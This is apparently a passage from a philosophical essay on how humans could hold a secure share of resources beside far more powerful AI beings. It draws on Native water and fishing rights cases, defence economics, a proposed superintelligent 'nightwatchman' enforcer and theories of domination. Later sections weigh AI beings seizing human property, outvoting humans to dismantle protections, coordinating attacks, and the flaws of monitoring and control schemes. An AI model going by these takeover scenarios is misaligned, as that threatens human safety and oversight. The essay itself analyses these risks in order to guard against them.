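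But limits on copying could be intrusive too. Bostrom and Shulman think an AI might be able to create conscious beings within its own mind, so preventing abuse could require monitoring its private thoughts. A digital mind might find this as invasive as a woman would find a compulsory pregnancy test. It might also need copies for reasons other than having a family, such as surviving a hardware failure. The law could allow for this by limiting only running copies, since a stored backup uses hardly any energy and isn't living a life of its own.

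Companies and governments that create minds for profit or power, without a parent's concern for them, can be a greater danger than AI beings who want descendants. Bostrom and Shulman worry about this, and think the law should forbid creating minds that wouldn't have good enough lives, whether because of how others would treat them or how they are made. Such rules would protect digital minds as well as the humans who have to share resources with them.

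The hardest case is copies that somebody has already made illegally. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that such copies might have less political power than similar minds with a lawful origin, because otherwise people would have an incentive to make them. But the copies have done nothing wrong, and most people would be appalled if a country with a two-child limit denied third children the vote. Yet if a politician could make ten million loyal copies overnight and all of them could vote, everyone else's vote would be worthless. It would be better to prevent illegal copying, even if that meant inspecting large computers, than to have to choose between these injustices.

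Humans will need limits on copying to protect themselves if some of them become software. If a woman uploaded her mind and doubled the number of her copies every day, the copies would outnumber ten billion biological people in 34 days. If AI beings had promised a megawatt to every human, her copies could claim more than everyone else combined. If humanity instead had a fixed total to divide equally, everyone else would soon be left with almost nothing. A limit on how fast anyone may multiply would stop her and leave biological parents as free as they are now.

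## How courts have measured a share reserved for a people

Courts in the United States and Canada have decided how much water or fish a people keeps when others control most of what surrounds it. Some courts set the amount once, and others let it change with the people's needs. None of these cases involved AI, so they apply to humans living beside AI beings only by analogy.

The analogy fails in several ways. The parties were equal human beings, so nobody could claim to get 10,000 times as much well-being from a gallon of water. The Native peoples had also lived on the land for thousands of years before settlers took most of it, by force or through treaties made under pressure. They were keeping part of what had been theirs, which resembles humanity's claim to Earth much more than its claim to Andromeda. The judges were also part of the governments that had taken the land. Their rulings show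 how people can measure a share and who bears the loss from mistakes, but they are poor evidence of how large a just share would be.

### Water that came with the land

In 1888 the Gros Ventre and Assiniboine peoples gave up most of a large territory in Montana and kept the Fort Belknap reservation as a "permanent home and abiding place". Their agreement with the government didn't mention water. Settlers later dammed the Milk River upstream, and the government sued them on the tribes' behalf.

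In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the tribes on a reservation and upheld an order protecting a flow of 5,000 miner's inches, about 3.4 cubic metres a second. The Court reasoned that the land was practically valueless without irrigation and that judges should read an ambiguous agreement in the Indians' favour. Settlers who also used the water had claimed that they built farms and schools without any notice that it was reserved, that losing it would ruin them, and that springs and streams on the reservation could supply the tribes instead.

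Under *Winters*, a reservation is entitled to as much water as its purposes require, including future purposes, with no final number. The Arizona Supreme Court's 2001 decision *In re the General Adjudication of All Rights to Use Water* explains that this right dates from the creation of the reservation, so it takes priority over the rights of anyone who starts using the water later. Later users therefore bear the risk of error. A tribe also keeps its right when it doesn't use the water, whereas an ordinary user in Arizona loses a water right after five years without using it.

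A people doesn't need a treaty to have such a right. In *United States v. Walker River Irr. Dist.* (1939), the trial court had distinguished *Winters* because the Paiutes were at war with the settlers when the government set aside their reservation, which made an agreement impossible. The Ninth Circuit found an implied right anyway, but measured it by what some seventy years of experience suggested the people needed, which was enough water for about 2,100 acres. That measure would disadvantage a people that had been too poor to dig more canals.

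By the reasoning in *Winters*, AI beings who left Earth to humanity would also have reserved the sunlight that keeps it habitable, even if nobody had mentioned light. They couldn't then block that sunlight by surrounding the Sun with collectors.

### Counting acres instead of people

Half a century later, in *Arizona v. California* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how much water five reservations along the Colorado River were entitled to. Arizona wanted to base the amount on the Indians' "reasonably foreseeable needs", which the Court took to mean the number of Indians there would be. The Court said no one could do more than guess at their future numbers and needs. It based the amount on land instead, reserving enough water to irrigate every acre that could practicably be irrigated.

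This came to about 1,000,000 acre-feet a year for 135,000 acres, or 7.4 acre-feet per acre. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot.) The same judgment divided the first 7,500,000 acre-feet of the lower river among three states. The five reservations could therefore divert up to about 13 percent of that amount, though some of the diverted water would flow back to the river.

The amount of water reserved for a tribe stays the same whatever happens to its population. If the tribe grows tenfold, each member has a tenth as much water, and if it shrinks, the remaining members keep the full amount. A 1979 decree made clear that irrigation was only the basis for calculating the amount, so a tribe could use its water for other purposes, such as supplying a factory or a town.

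Other people in the same state have less water because of the reservation, since the Court counted all uses within a state against that state's share. They also bear much of the risk of drought, because the Court let the Secretary of the Interior choose how to divide a shortage but required him to respect rights as old as the tribes'.

The tribes bear the risk of measurement errors, even those made by the government as their trustee. When the tribes and the government asked for more water because the government had overlooked some irrigable land, the Court refused in 1983, to keep settled rights final. A later decree in *Arizona v. California* allowed adjustments if the reservations' boundaries were finally determined, but still by counting irrigable acres. A tribe could therefore get more water by proving that it owned more land, but population growth did not increase its share.

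AI beings could similarly measure humanity's share by what a planet can support instead of by how many people live on it. They wouldn't have to forecast births over the next million years, and neither side could enlarge its share by multiplying. But the share would depend heavily on which planet they measured, and a people confined to barren rock would get very little.

### The needs of a permanent home

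Arizona's highest court raised a similar objection to counting acres. A tribe with flat land beside a river could claim enormous amounts of water, while one in the mountains might get hardly any. Tribes also had an incentive to design huge farms that nobody would build. In 2001 the court rejected irrigable acreage as the exclusive measure and replaced it with a list of factors, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re the General Adjudication of All Rights to Use Water* (2002).

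Under the new formula, a tribe's share is the water it needs for a permanent homeland. Judges consider the tribe's history and culture, its land and other resources, its economic plans, its past use of water, and its present and projected population. Plans for new industries count if they are practical and make economic sense. The Arizona Supreme Court thought it futile to look for the original purpose of each piece of land. The boundaries of the Gila River Indian Community, for instance, changed ten times between 1859 and 1915, and tying water to each parcel's purpose would have created an unworkable patchwork of water rights.

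The court contrasted this generous approach with the rule for other federal land, which gets only the minimum water its original purpose requires. At Devil's Hole, a pool in the Death Valley National Monument, that meant only enough water to preserve a rare desert fish. AI beings who wanted only to preserve *Homo sapiens* might give humans a similar minimum, but a homeland has to leave room for its people to change their plans.

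Even so, the homeland standard is less open-ended than it sounds, because judges consider a tribe's future only once, when they set the amount, and the case then ends in a decree. The tribe bears most of the loss if they underestimate its growth, and other users lose water they might have needed more if they overestimate it.

Assessing every need also takes a very long time. In Arizona, according to Kinsey (2023), an official called a special master resolves objections to survey reports and recommends a decree, then a judge hears further objections before issuing a final decree for the watershed. The litigation began in the 1970s, and final decrees were still pending in 2023. The Gila River Indian Community negotiated a settlement instead of having its share set under Arizona's needs-based standard. Congress passed the necessary law in 2004, giving the community about 653,500 acre-feet of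 water a year, and the Arizona Supreme Court later upheld the lower court's approval of the settlement.

A fixed amount of water can also shrink if neighbours pump the same water from underground. The Navajo Nation Water Rights Commission's *Gila River Arizona* reports that in 1999 the Arizona Supreme Court extended reserved rights to cover groundwater and gave their holders more protection from other people's pumping than ordinary users have.

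### Half the fish, or a moderate living

Fishing cases use rules tied more directly to need. In the 1850s, tribes in what is now western Washington gave up most of their land in return for small reservations, cash and guarantees, including the right to keep fishing, as a federal court recounts in *United States v. Washington*. The treaties let them fish "in common with" the settlers. Washington State argued much later that this phrase gave each Indian only the same chance to catch fish as anyone else.

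Judge George Boldt disagreed in 1974, ruling that the tribes were entitled to half the salmon. According to Cultural Survival, this split a single commercial fishery into one for all citizens and one for the tribes. When the state's fisheries department tried to divide the catch evenly, as a federal court had ordered, the state supreme court struck down the regulations. The court held that the department could conserve fish but had no power to correct "social imbalances", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Ass'n v. Tollefson* (1977).

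The U.S. Supreme Court largely upheld Boldt in *Washington v. Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Association* (1979). As the U.S. Department of Justice explains in *U.S. v. Washington*, tribes may take up to half the harvest, but no more than they need for a livelihood, "that is to say, a moderate living". A tribe's share can therefore fall below half. The Court gave the example of a tribe that could no longer justify half of a run because it had dwindled to a few members or found other ways to support itself. A tribe that doubled in size or wanted to get rich would still be limited to half.

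About 800 Indians and 6,600 other people fished commercially in the state at the time, so an even split gave the average tribal fisher roughly eight times as much as the average non-tribal fisher. The Court defended the split as a division between the two parties to a treaty. AI beings who had signed no treaty with humanity could say that this defense gave them no reason to start from half, and they might prefer to divide resources by population.

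Both sides share the risk of a bad year under this rule, because both halves shrink when the salmon run is small. But the stronger side could make the tribes' half worthless by ruining the rivers. In 2018 an evenly divided Supreme Court left in place an order requiring Washington to replace road culverts that blocked salmon from their spawning grounds. Humans who owned a percentage of a star's output would need similar protection if AI beings could dismantle the star.

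Canada's rule sets no fixed percentage. Donald Marshall Jr., a Mi'kmaq man from Nova Scotia, was prosecuted for selling eels he had caught without a licence. In *R. v. Marshall* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld his people's right, under treaties of 1760 and 1761, to fish and trade for "necessaries". The modern equivalent is a moderate livelihood, meaning food, clothing and housing with a few amenities, but not the accumulation of wealth. The government may limit the catch to what would provide families with such a livelihood by present-day standards, and may restrict the right further with justification, such as conserving fish.

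Suppose a Mi'kmaq family needs to earn $60,000 a year and makes a profit of $5 on each pound of lobster. It can claim 12,000 pounds. If its profit doubles to $10 a pound, it can claim only 6,000. The treaty doesn't let it claim more to pay for a second house. If there are twice as many families, they can claim twice as much in total, and if the country becomes richer, the $60,000 should presumably rise too.

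Because the judgment put no dollar figure on a moderate livelihood, people have kept fighting over what it means. In September 2020 the Sipekne'katik First Nation issued its own lobster licences for a fishery outside the federal season. Commercial fishers protested that the fishery would damage the stock, and arsonists burned down a building used to store lobster. The next year the federal government began authorising fisheries under plans drawn up with Mi'kmaq communities, but only within the ordinary season. Several communities accepted these terms, while others objected to federal control over a right the court had already recognised.

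Since 1999, Canada's federal government has spent hundreds of millions of dollars buying licences from willing sellers and equipping Indigenous communities to fish. Taxpayers have therefore borne part of a burden that would otherwise have fallen entirely on the nearest fishing villages. AI beings could similarly spread the burden of a human share among themselves, instead of placing it all on those closest to Earth.

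### Whether the stronger side has to deliver

A legal right to water doesn't provide the means to deliver it. In an article on federal water projects and the *Winters* doctrine, Shay notes that people in the American West nearly always have to store and divert water before they can use it for economic development. About a third of households on the Navajo reservation have no running water.

The Navajo Nation began asking to take part in *Arizona v. California* in 1956, according to the University of Arizona's *Supreme Court rules the US is not required to ensure access*, but the case settled the water rights of five other tribes without including the Navajo. The Navajo Nation sued the federal government in 2003. It wanted the government to assess the tribe's needs, plan how to meet them, and potentially build pipelines, pumps and wells, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Arizona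 v. Navajo Nation* (2023).

The tribe lost by five votes to four. The majority accepted that the 1868 treaty had reserved the water the reservation needed, but found that the government had no duty to take active steps to secure it. Such a duty generally has to come from a document that creates a trust (University of Colorado, 2023), and the majority found nothing in the treaty that created one. The tribe also argued that the government controlled the water, but the court answered that control alone doesn't make the government liable (U.S. Supreme Court, 2023). Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the tribe was asking for much less, only that the government find out what water it already held on the tribe's behalf.

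If AI beings followed the majority, they could grant humans 0.01 percent of the Sun's output and leave them to collect it, even if humans had no spacecraft and couldn't use any of it. AI beings would still have to not interfere with that share, as the settlers in Montana did. But the ruling interprets one treaty and the law of trusts, so it doesn't settle whether it is fair to leave people with a share they can't use. It seems hard to reject the dissent's minimum, which is that whoever controls a share on someone else's behalf should at least be able to tell them how large it is.

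### What each rule costs everyone else

Suppose a river provides 1,000 units of water a year. A people living beside it needs 100 now, and a judge predicts that they will eventually need 200. Their land could use 300. The table applies four of the courts' rules to this river, assuming that fixed rights come first in a drought.

| Rule | Share at the start | If the people's needs rise to 800 | If the river shrinks to 500 and needs stay at 100 |
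|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigable land | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Homeland, forecast once | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Moderate living, at most half | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Moderate livelihood, no fixed ceiling | 100 | 800, if conservation allows | 100 |

The first two rules are static. They leave the neighbours with less at the start and in a drought, but the neighbours know the most they can lose. Under the third rule the neighbours' share could fall from 900 to 500, and under the fourth to 200. Only the fourth rule keeps up with the people's needs in this example, but it is also the only one that could leave the neighbours with almost nothing.

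The static rules take less from others at first than the table shows, because water that a tribe doesn't use flows on to somebody else. But the neighbours may build towns that depend on that water. When the tribe needs it, those neighbours may feel robbed, as the settlers in *Winters* did. AI beings who borrowed humanity's unused starlight could avoid this by agreeing beforehand how to return it.

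These cases give some support to fixing humanity's share once, provided the share is generous and someone can correct mistakes in measuring it. Judges capped tribal shares partly because every extra fish or acre-foot came from a neighbour who also needed it. AI beings with a galaxy could err on the generous side and lose almost nothing. If they instead gave people a tenth of what they needed, those people would suffer for as long as the rule lasted.

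## Whether a small share can be held securely

When Washington State ignored the tribes' fishing rights, the tribes could go to a federal court with more power than the state. AI beings who hold nearly everything would have no such court above them. To keep a small reserve, humans might defend it themselves or rely on either a neutral enforcer or AI beings who want the agreement to last. Any of these would have to keep the reserve safe and should also leave humans free of domination. By Pettit's definition, that requires that nobody can take the reserve back at will, however unlikely they are to try.

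### What a legal title is worth

Simon Lermen argued in January 2026 that property claims would not bind a superintelligence. He was criticising people who expect their shares in AI companies to buy them galaxies, but his argument applies equally to a reserve. He points out that property rights are entries in government databases and last only while somebody has the power to enforce them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they were stronger. A superintelligence might not have to break the law, since it could probably talk people into signing their property away. Lermen accepts that many AI beings might respect one another's property to avoid war, but he sees no reason for them to respect humans' property.

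Lermen predicts what AI beings would do, but this doesn't show that they would be entitled to do it. The Aztecs had a right to their gold even though they couldn't keep it. Lermen also assumes that AI beings would want the universe for themselves and wouldn't care much about human claims. But if they cared about keeping their word, a title could bind them just as it binds honest people.

Less scrupulous AI beings might also have a reason to respect humanity's title if they owned property and made contracts under the same laws as humans, because violating it would weaken their own titles. But AI beings who held 99.99 percent of everything could easily write new laws that protected only one another. A title is therefore secure only if humans can defend it or someone stronger is willing to.

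### Whether humans could defend a small share themselves

If military power is proportional to resources, people with 0.01 percent of the reachable universe would be outmatched 9,999 to one. They would still be outmatched 99 to one with 1 percent, and nine to one with 10 percent. They would need about half of everything to be evenly matched.

These odds matter less if attacking costs much more than defending. Suppose an attacker has to spend d times as much as the defender to win. AI beings who wanted the reserve for its resources would attack only if they expected to gain more than they spent. If humans spend a fraction f of their share on defence, an attack costs d × f of the share, and the attacker captures at most the remaining 1 - f. The attack is a losing investment when

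f > 1/(1 + d).

If overcoming a defence takes nine times the resources used to build it, humans can make conquest unprofitable by devoting slightly more than a tenth of their share to defence. That fraction doesn't depend on the size of the share, so a small share could be as safe as a large one, as long as it is big enough to support a working defence.

But some attackers might not care about profit. AI beings who feared that humans were building a hostile superintelligence might spend far more than the reserve was worth. If they spent everything they had, humans with 0.01 percent could hold them off only if d were at least 9,999, while humans with 10 percent would need a d of at least nine.

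Nobody has fought a war between stars, so estimates of d rest on physics and much guesswork. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies whose civilisations have developed every useful technology and can use all the energy of their stars. He concludes that an attacker would need far more resources than the defender if both sides are equally capable and paranoid and nothing can travel faster than light. He adds that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about the details.

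In a talk about this analysis for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Wiblin compares three weapons. The first is a laser powered by the stars of a whole galaxy, which might deliver 10^35 watts to a planet-sized target. By his figures, it could blow Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, with no warning. But an attacker in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a planet, whose orbit is predictable, but not a space habitat that kept changing course at random.

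An attacker could instead launch projectiles that steer themselves. If they traveled at 90 percent of the speed of light, the defender would have up to a quarter of a million years of warning. The defender could make them miss without destroying them by giving them a small push with a laser, which takes much less energy than launching them. Invasion fleets would be even less effective, because they would have to slow down before they arrived and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

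These advantages belong to a civilisation spread across a galaxy. Wiblin stresses that people who live on Earth, or anywhere else with a predictable orbit, are about as vulnerable as they could be. AI beings around the same Sun would also be much closer than Andromeda. A laser in a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun could hit Earth in 5 to 12 minutes. To get the full defensive benefit, humans would have to take stars apart for fuel and scatter among billions of moving habitats, which doesn't help people who mainly want to stay on Earth.

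Humans might also need to keep expanding. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that AI systems built to defend people might never settle space, because the governments or companies controlling them might lack the mandate or desire to do so. A defender limited to Earth's sunlight would be far too weak to resist a rival who had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. A share that was safe when AI beings granted it could therefore become indefensible if those beings kept expanding.

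Whether a share can be isolated may matter more than its size. If humans held a whole group of galaxies by the time the expansion of space cut it off from the others, AI beings elsewhere couldn't interfere with them, and humans would need no protector against domination from outside. The Milky Way's group would be enough, though it gives off only a few billionths of the starlight in the reachable universe. A larger share of one star in every 10,000, scattered among stars that AI beings controlled, would never become safe in this way.

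Humans who successfully defended their reserve could still be dominated from within. Very capable AI systems would watch for projectiles and aim lasers at them, and whoever controlled those systems could control everyone on the reserve. If nobody could control them, humans would be at the mercy of the systems guarding them instead of a powerful neighbour.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

A neutral enforcer could protect humans too weak to protect themselves. One candidate is the superintelligent "nightwatchman" that Forethought proposed in August 2026 for every probe to carry. The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and their property and enforces their contracts.

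The nightwatchman would enforce a short code against seizing other people's property, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. To do this, it would always have to be stronger than everyone else in its star system. It would monitor industry and make sure any new superintelligence either shared its aims or couldn't interfere with it. It would also stop probes from leaving the system unless they carried a copy of it, so settlers couldn't escape the code by moving elsewhere. Otherwise, people in each system could govern themselves as they liked.

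Forethought wants the nightwatchman even if defence turns out to take few resources. Nobody could stop an unconquerable civilisation from torturing its inhabitants. Such a civilisation might also be able to trigger "false vacuum decay", a hypothetical process that would destroy everything in a bubble growing at the speed of light. No defence would protect a human reserve from that, and nobody could punish the culprits afterwards.

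If the nightwatchman worked, it would protect a single star as well as a million galaxies, so the size of humanity's share would not affect its safety. But Forethought admits that the proposal has serious drawbacks. One is that a bad code could be locked in forever. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, while somebody would find a way around one that was too narrow or too easy to change.

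Another drawback is that identical nightwatchmen could all fail together. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. Using one design everywhere would then carry a 1 percent chance of losing every system. With ten independent designs, there is almost no chance that all of them are flawed, but about a 10 percent chance that at least one is. Ten designs are better for protecting property, because a flaw would expose only part of humanity's share, but a single design would be safer if one unguarded system could destroy the universe.

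The nightwatchman would also have to watch people closely, perhaps in every large factory. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space has separated the groups of galaxies from one another, though nothing would then prevent cruelty within each group. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman could enforce only the narrow code, and nobody yet knows how to give such guarantees for a superintelligence.

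For humans with a small share, the greatest danger may be the procedure for changing the nightwatchmen's code. Forethought says that "legitimate authorities" should be able to update it, for example after a vote by everyone. Digital minds could easily outvote humans and abolish the reserve, and the nightwatchmen would then help to take it.

Humans would therefore need a veto over changes to their own protection. Similarly, Americans can amend almost anything in the United States Constitution, but they can't take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Such a veto would let AI beings improve the rest of the code without putting the reserve at risk.

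A reliable nightwatchman, subject to a veto, might end domination instead of becoming a new master. A wall can stop a burglar without dominating the people inside, because it has no will. But a nightwatchman, unlike a wall, would need to recognise weapons that didn't exist when it was designed and decide what counts as stealing a star. The more judgment it used, the more humans would depend on that judgment being good.

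### Digital minds who want to keep the agreement

Shulman and Bostrom suggest relying on AI beings themselves for protection. People could create digital minds so that a large majority live very well and want to protect the arrangement that gives humans their share. These minds would uphold the relevant laws and customs and design later generations to do the same.

This would answer Lermen's objection, because AI beings who wanted to respect human property wouldn't need anyone to force them. It would also work best with a small share. Leaving humans 0.01 percent takes so little from anyone else that the AI beings would have few reasons to change their views. Many more of them might reconsider if they had to give up half the universe.

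The difficulty is making the desire last. If one mind in a thousand failed to pass it on in each generation, fewer than half would still have it after 700 generations. Minds that replaced themselves every day would reach that point in less than two years. The majority would have to check its successors carefully and correct mistakes before they spread, which is presumably why Shulman and Bostrom include the design of later generations in their proposal.

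They also worry that designing minds to consent might be wrong even if the result is good. Many people would object to parents editing their children's genes to make them obedient, because the parents would be shaping the children's wishes without involving the children's own minds.

Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why digital minds might differ from engineered children. First, a child has a natural starting point that parents can leave alone, while programmers have to choose some set of desires. Second, an engineered child might have deeper feelings that conflict with the desire her parents gave her, and might suffer from guilt or frustration. Designers might be able to give a digital mind desires that fit together, or add respect for humans in a way that hardly affects the rest of its life.

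The first reason shows that designers can't avoid choosing, but it doesn't show that they may choose whatever benefits them. Parents have to pick a school for their daughter, but they shouldn't pick one that trains her to be their servant. The second reason is more persuasive when the desire restricts the mind very little. A mind that wants to leave one small reserve alone can spend its life on almost anything else, whereas a mind designed to serve humans can't.

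Neither reason would justify changing the desires of AI beings who already control the galaxy. Those beings already have wishes, so there is a default, and rewriting their minds would be much more like brainwashing. Humans could instead try to persuade them to support the reserve. Persuasion would raise fewer moral worries, but AI beings who were free to change their minds might eventually withdraw their support.

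### Whether protectors can avoid becoming masters

All of these supporters would be kind to humans, but on Pettit's theory even a kind master dominates his slave. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that the theory leaves no way to escape such domination, even among human beings. The state protects each citizen from her neighbours, and the people protect her from the state by being ready to resist it. But a people strong enough to overthrow a government is also strong enough to dominate any one citizen, so she can escape the state's domination only by being under the people's power.

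Simpson supports this with a case in which a slave lives beside three masters, any two of whom could overpower him. If one wants to attack and the other two refuse, the slave's safety depends on both of them. If all three are kind, he is safer, but only because one master has changed his mind. Pettit doesn't count goodwill as protection from domination, so Simpson concludes that the slave is still dominated. By the same reasoning, everyone who lives among other people is unfree, as in Kolodny's example of the ten neighbours.

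Humans on a reserve would be in a similar position. AI beings strong enough to defend Earth against a hostile galaxy would be strong enough to take it themselves. Adding more protectors would not help, since they could join together too. Simpson concludes that freedom has to be compatible with relying on other people's virtue. If he is right, humans protected by trustworthy AI beings could be free, and republicans would be wrong to demand anything more. But he mentions that machines might one day offer protection that depends on nobody's will, and a simple enough nightwatchman would do roughly that.

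Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that people who could form a gang don't yet have a gang's power. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her successfully if they worked together. But two who wanted to attack her would each have to know that the other wanted to, and they would need a plan. In a decent society, a man who looked for an accomplice would risk exposing himself, so the two might never find each other. Until they do, Lovett and Pettit say, they don't dominate her.

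The same point explains how a people could restrain its government without dominating each citizen. Citizens may have newspapers, civic groups and memories of past protests that prepare them to resist a dictator. None of this prepares them to attack a random neighbour, and others would probably condemn anyone who proposed it. Lovett and Pettit accept that some groups dominate people without acting. Their example is the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, who all knew that the others would help throw out a Black customer.

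This reply seems right about joggers, but it is less reassuring for humans living beside AI beings. Two neighbours may take years to discover that they share a criminal wish, while digital minds might compare their intentions and agree on a plan in a second. A million copies of the same mind might all reach the same decision without exchanging a message. Lovett and Pettit also concede that if a group could organise itself very easily, its potential victim would have good reason to be afraid, though they wouldn't yet call her dominated. Humans might care more about having reason to be afraid than about whether they count as dominated.

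Distance would make conspiracy harder. AI beings in different galaxies would need millions of years to agree on an attack, and those with different designs would be less likely to think of it independently. Humans would therefore be safer with many protectors of different designs, spread over different star systems, than with one devoted guardian. The protectors could make detailed plans to defend the reserve but none to occupy it. Any AI being that suggested taking Earth would then risk turning the others against it.

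Even this arrangement would involve force. *Domination and Enforcement* suggests that a state's enforcement of its rules, even when justified, is still unfortunate from the point of view of freedom. AI beings might reasonably say the same about protectors who watched them to keep humans safe. They would have a stronger complaint if the protectors watched only them, so humans who wanted this protection would probably have to accept being inspected too.
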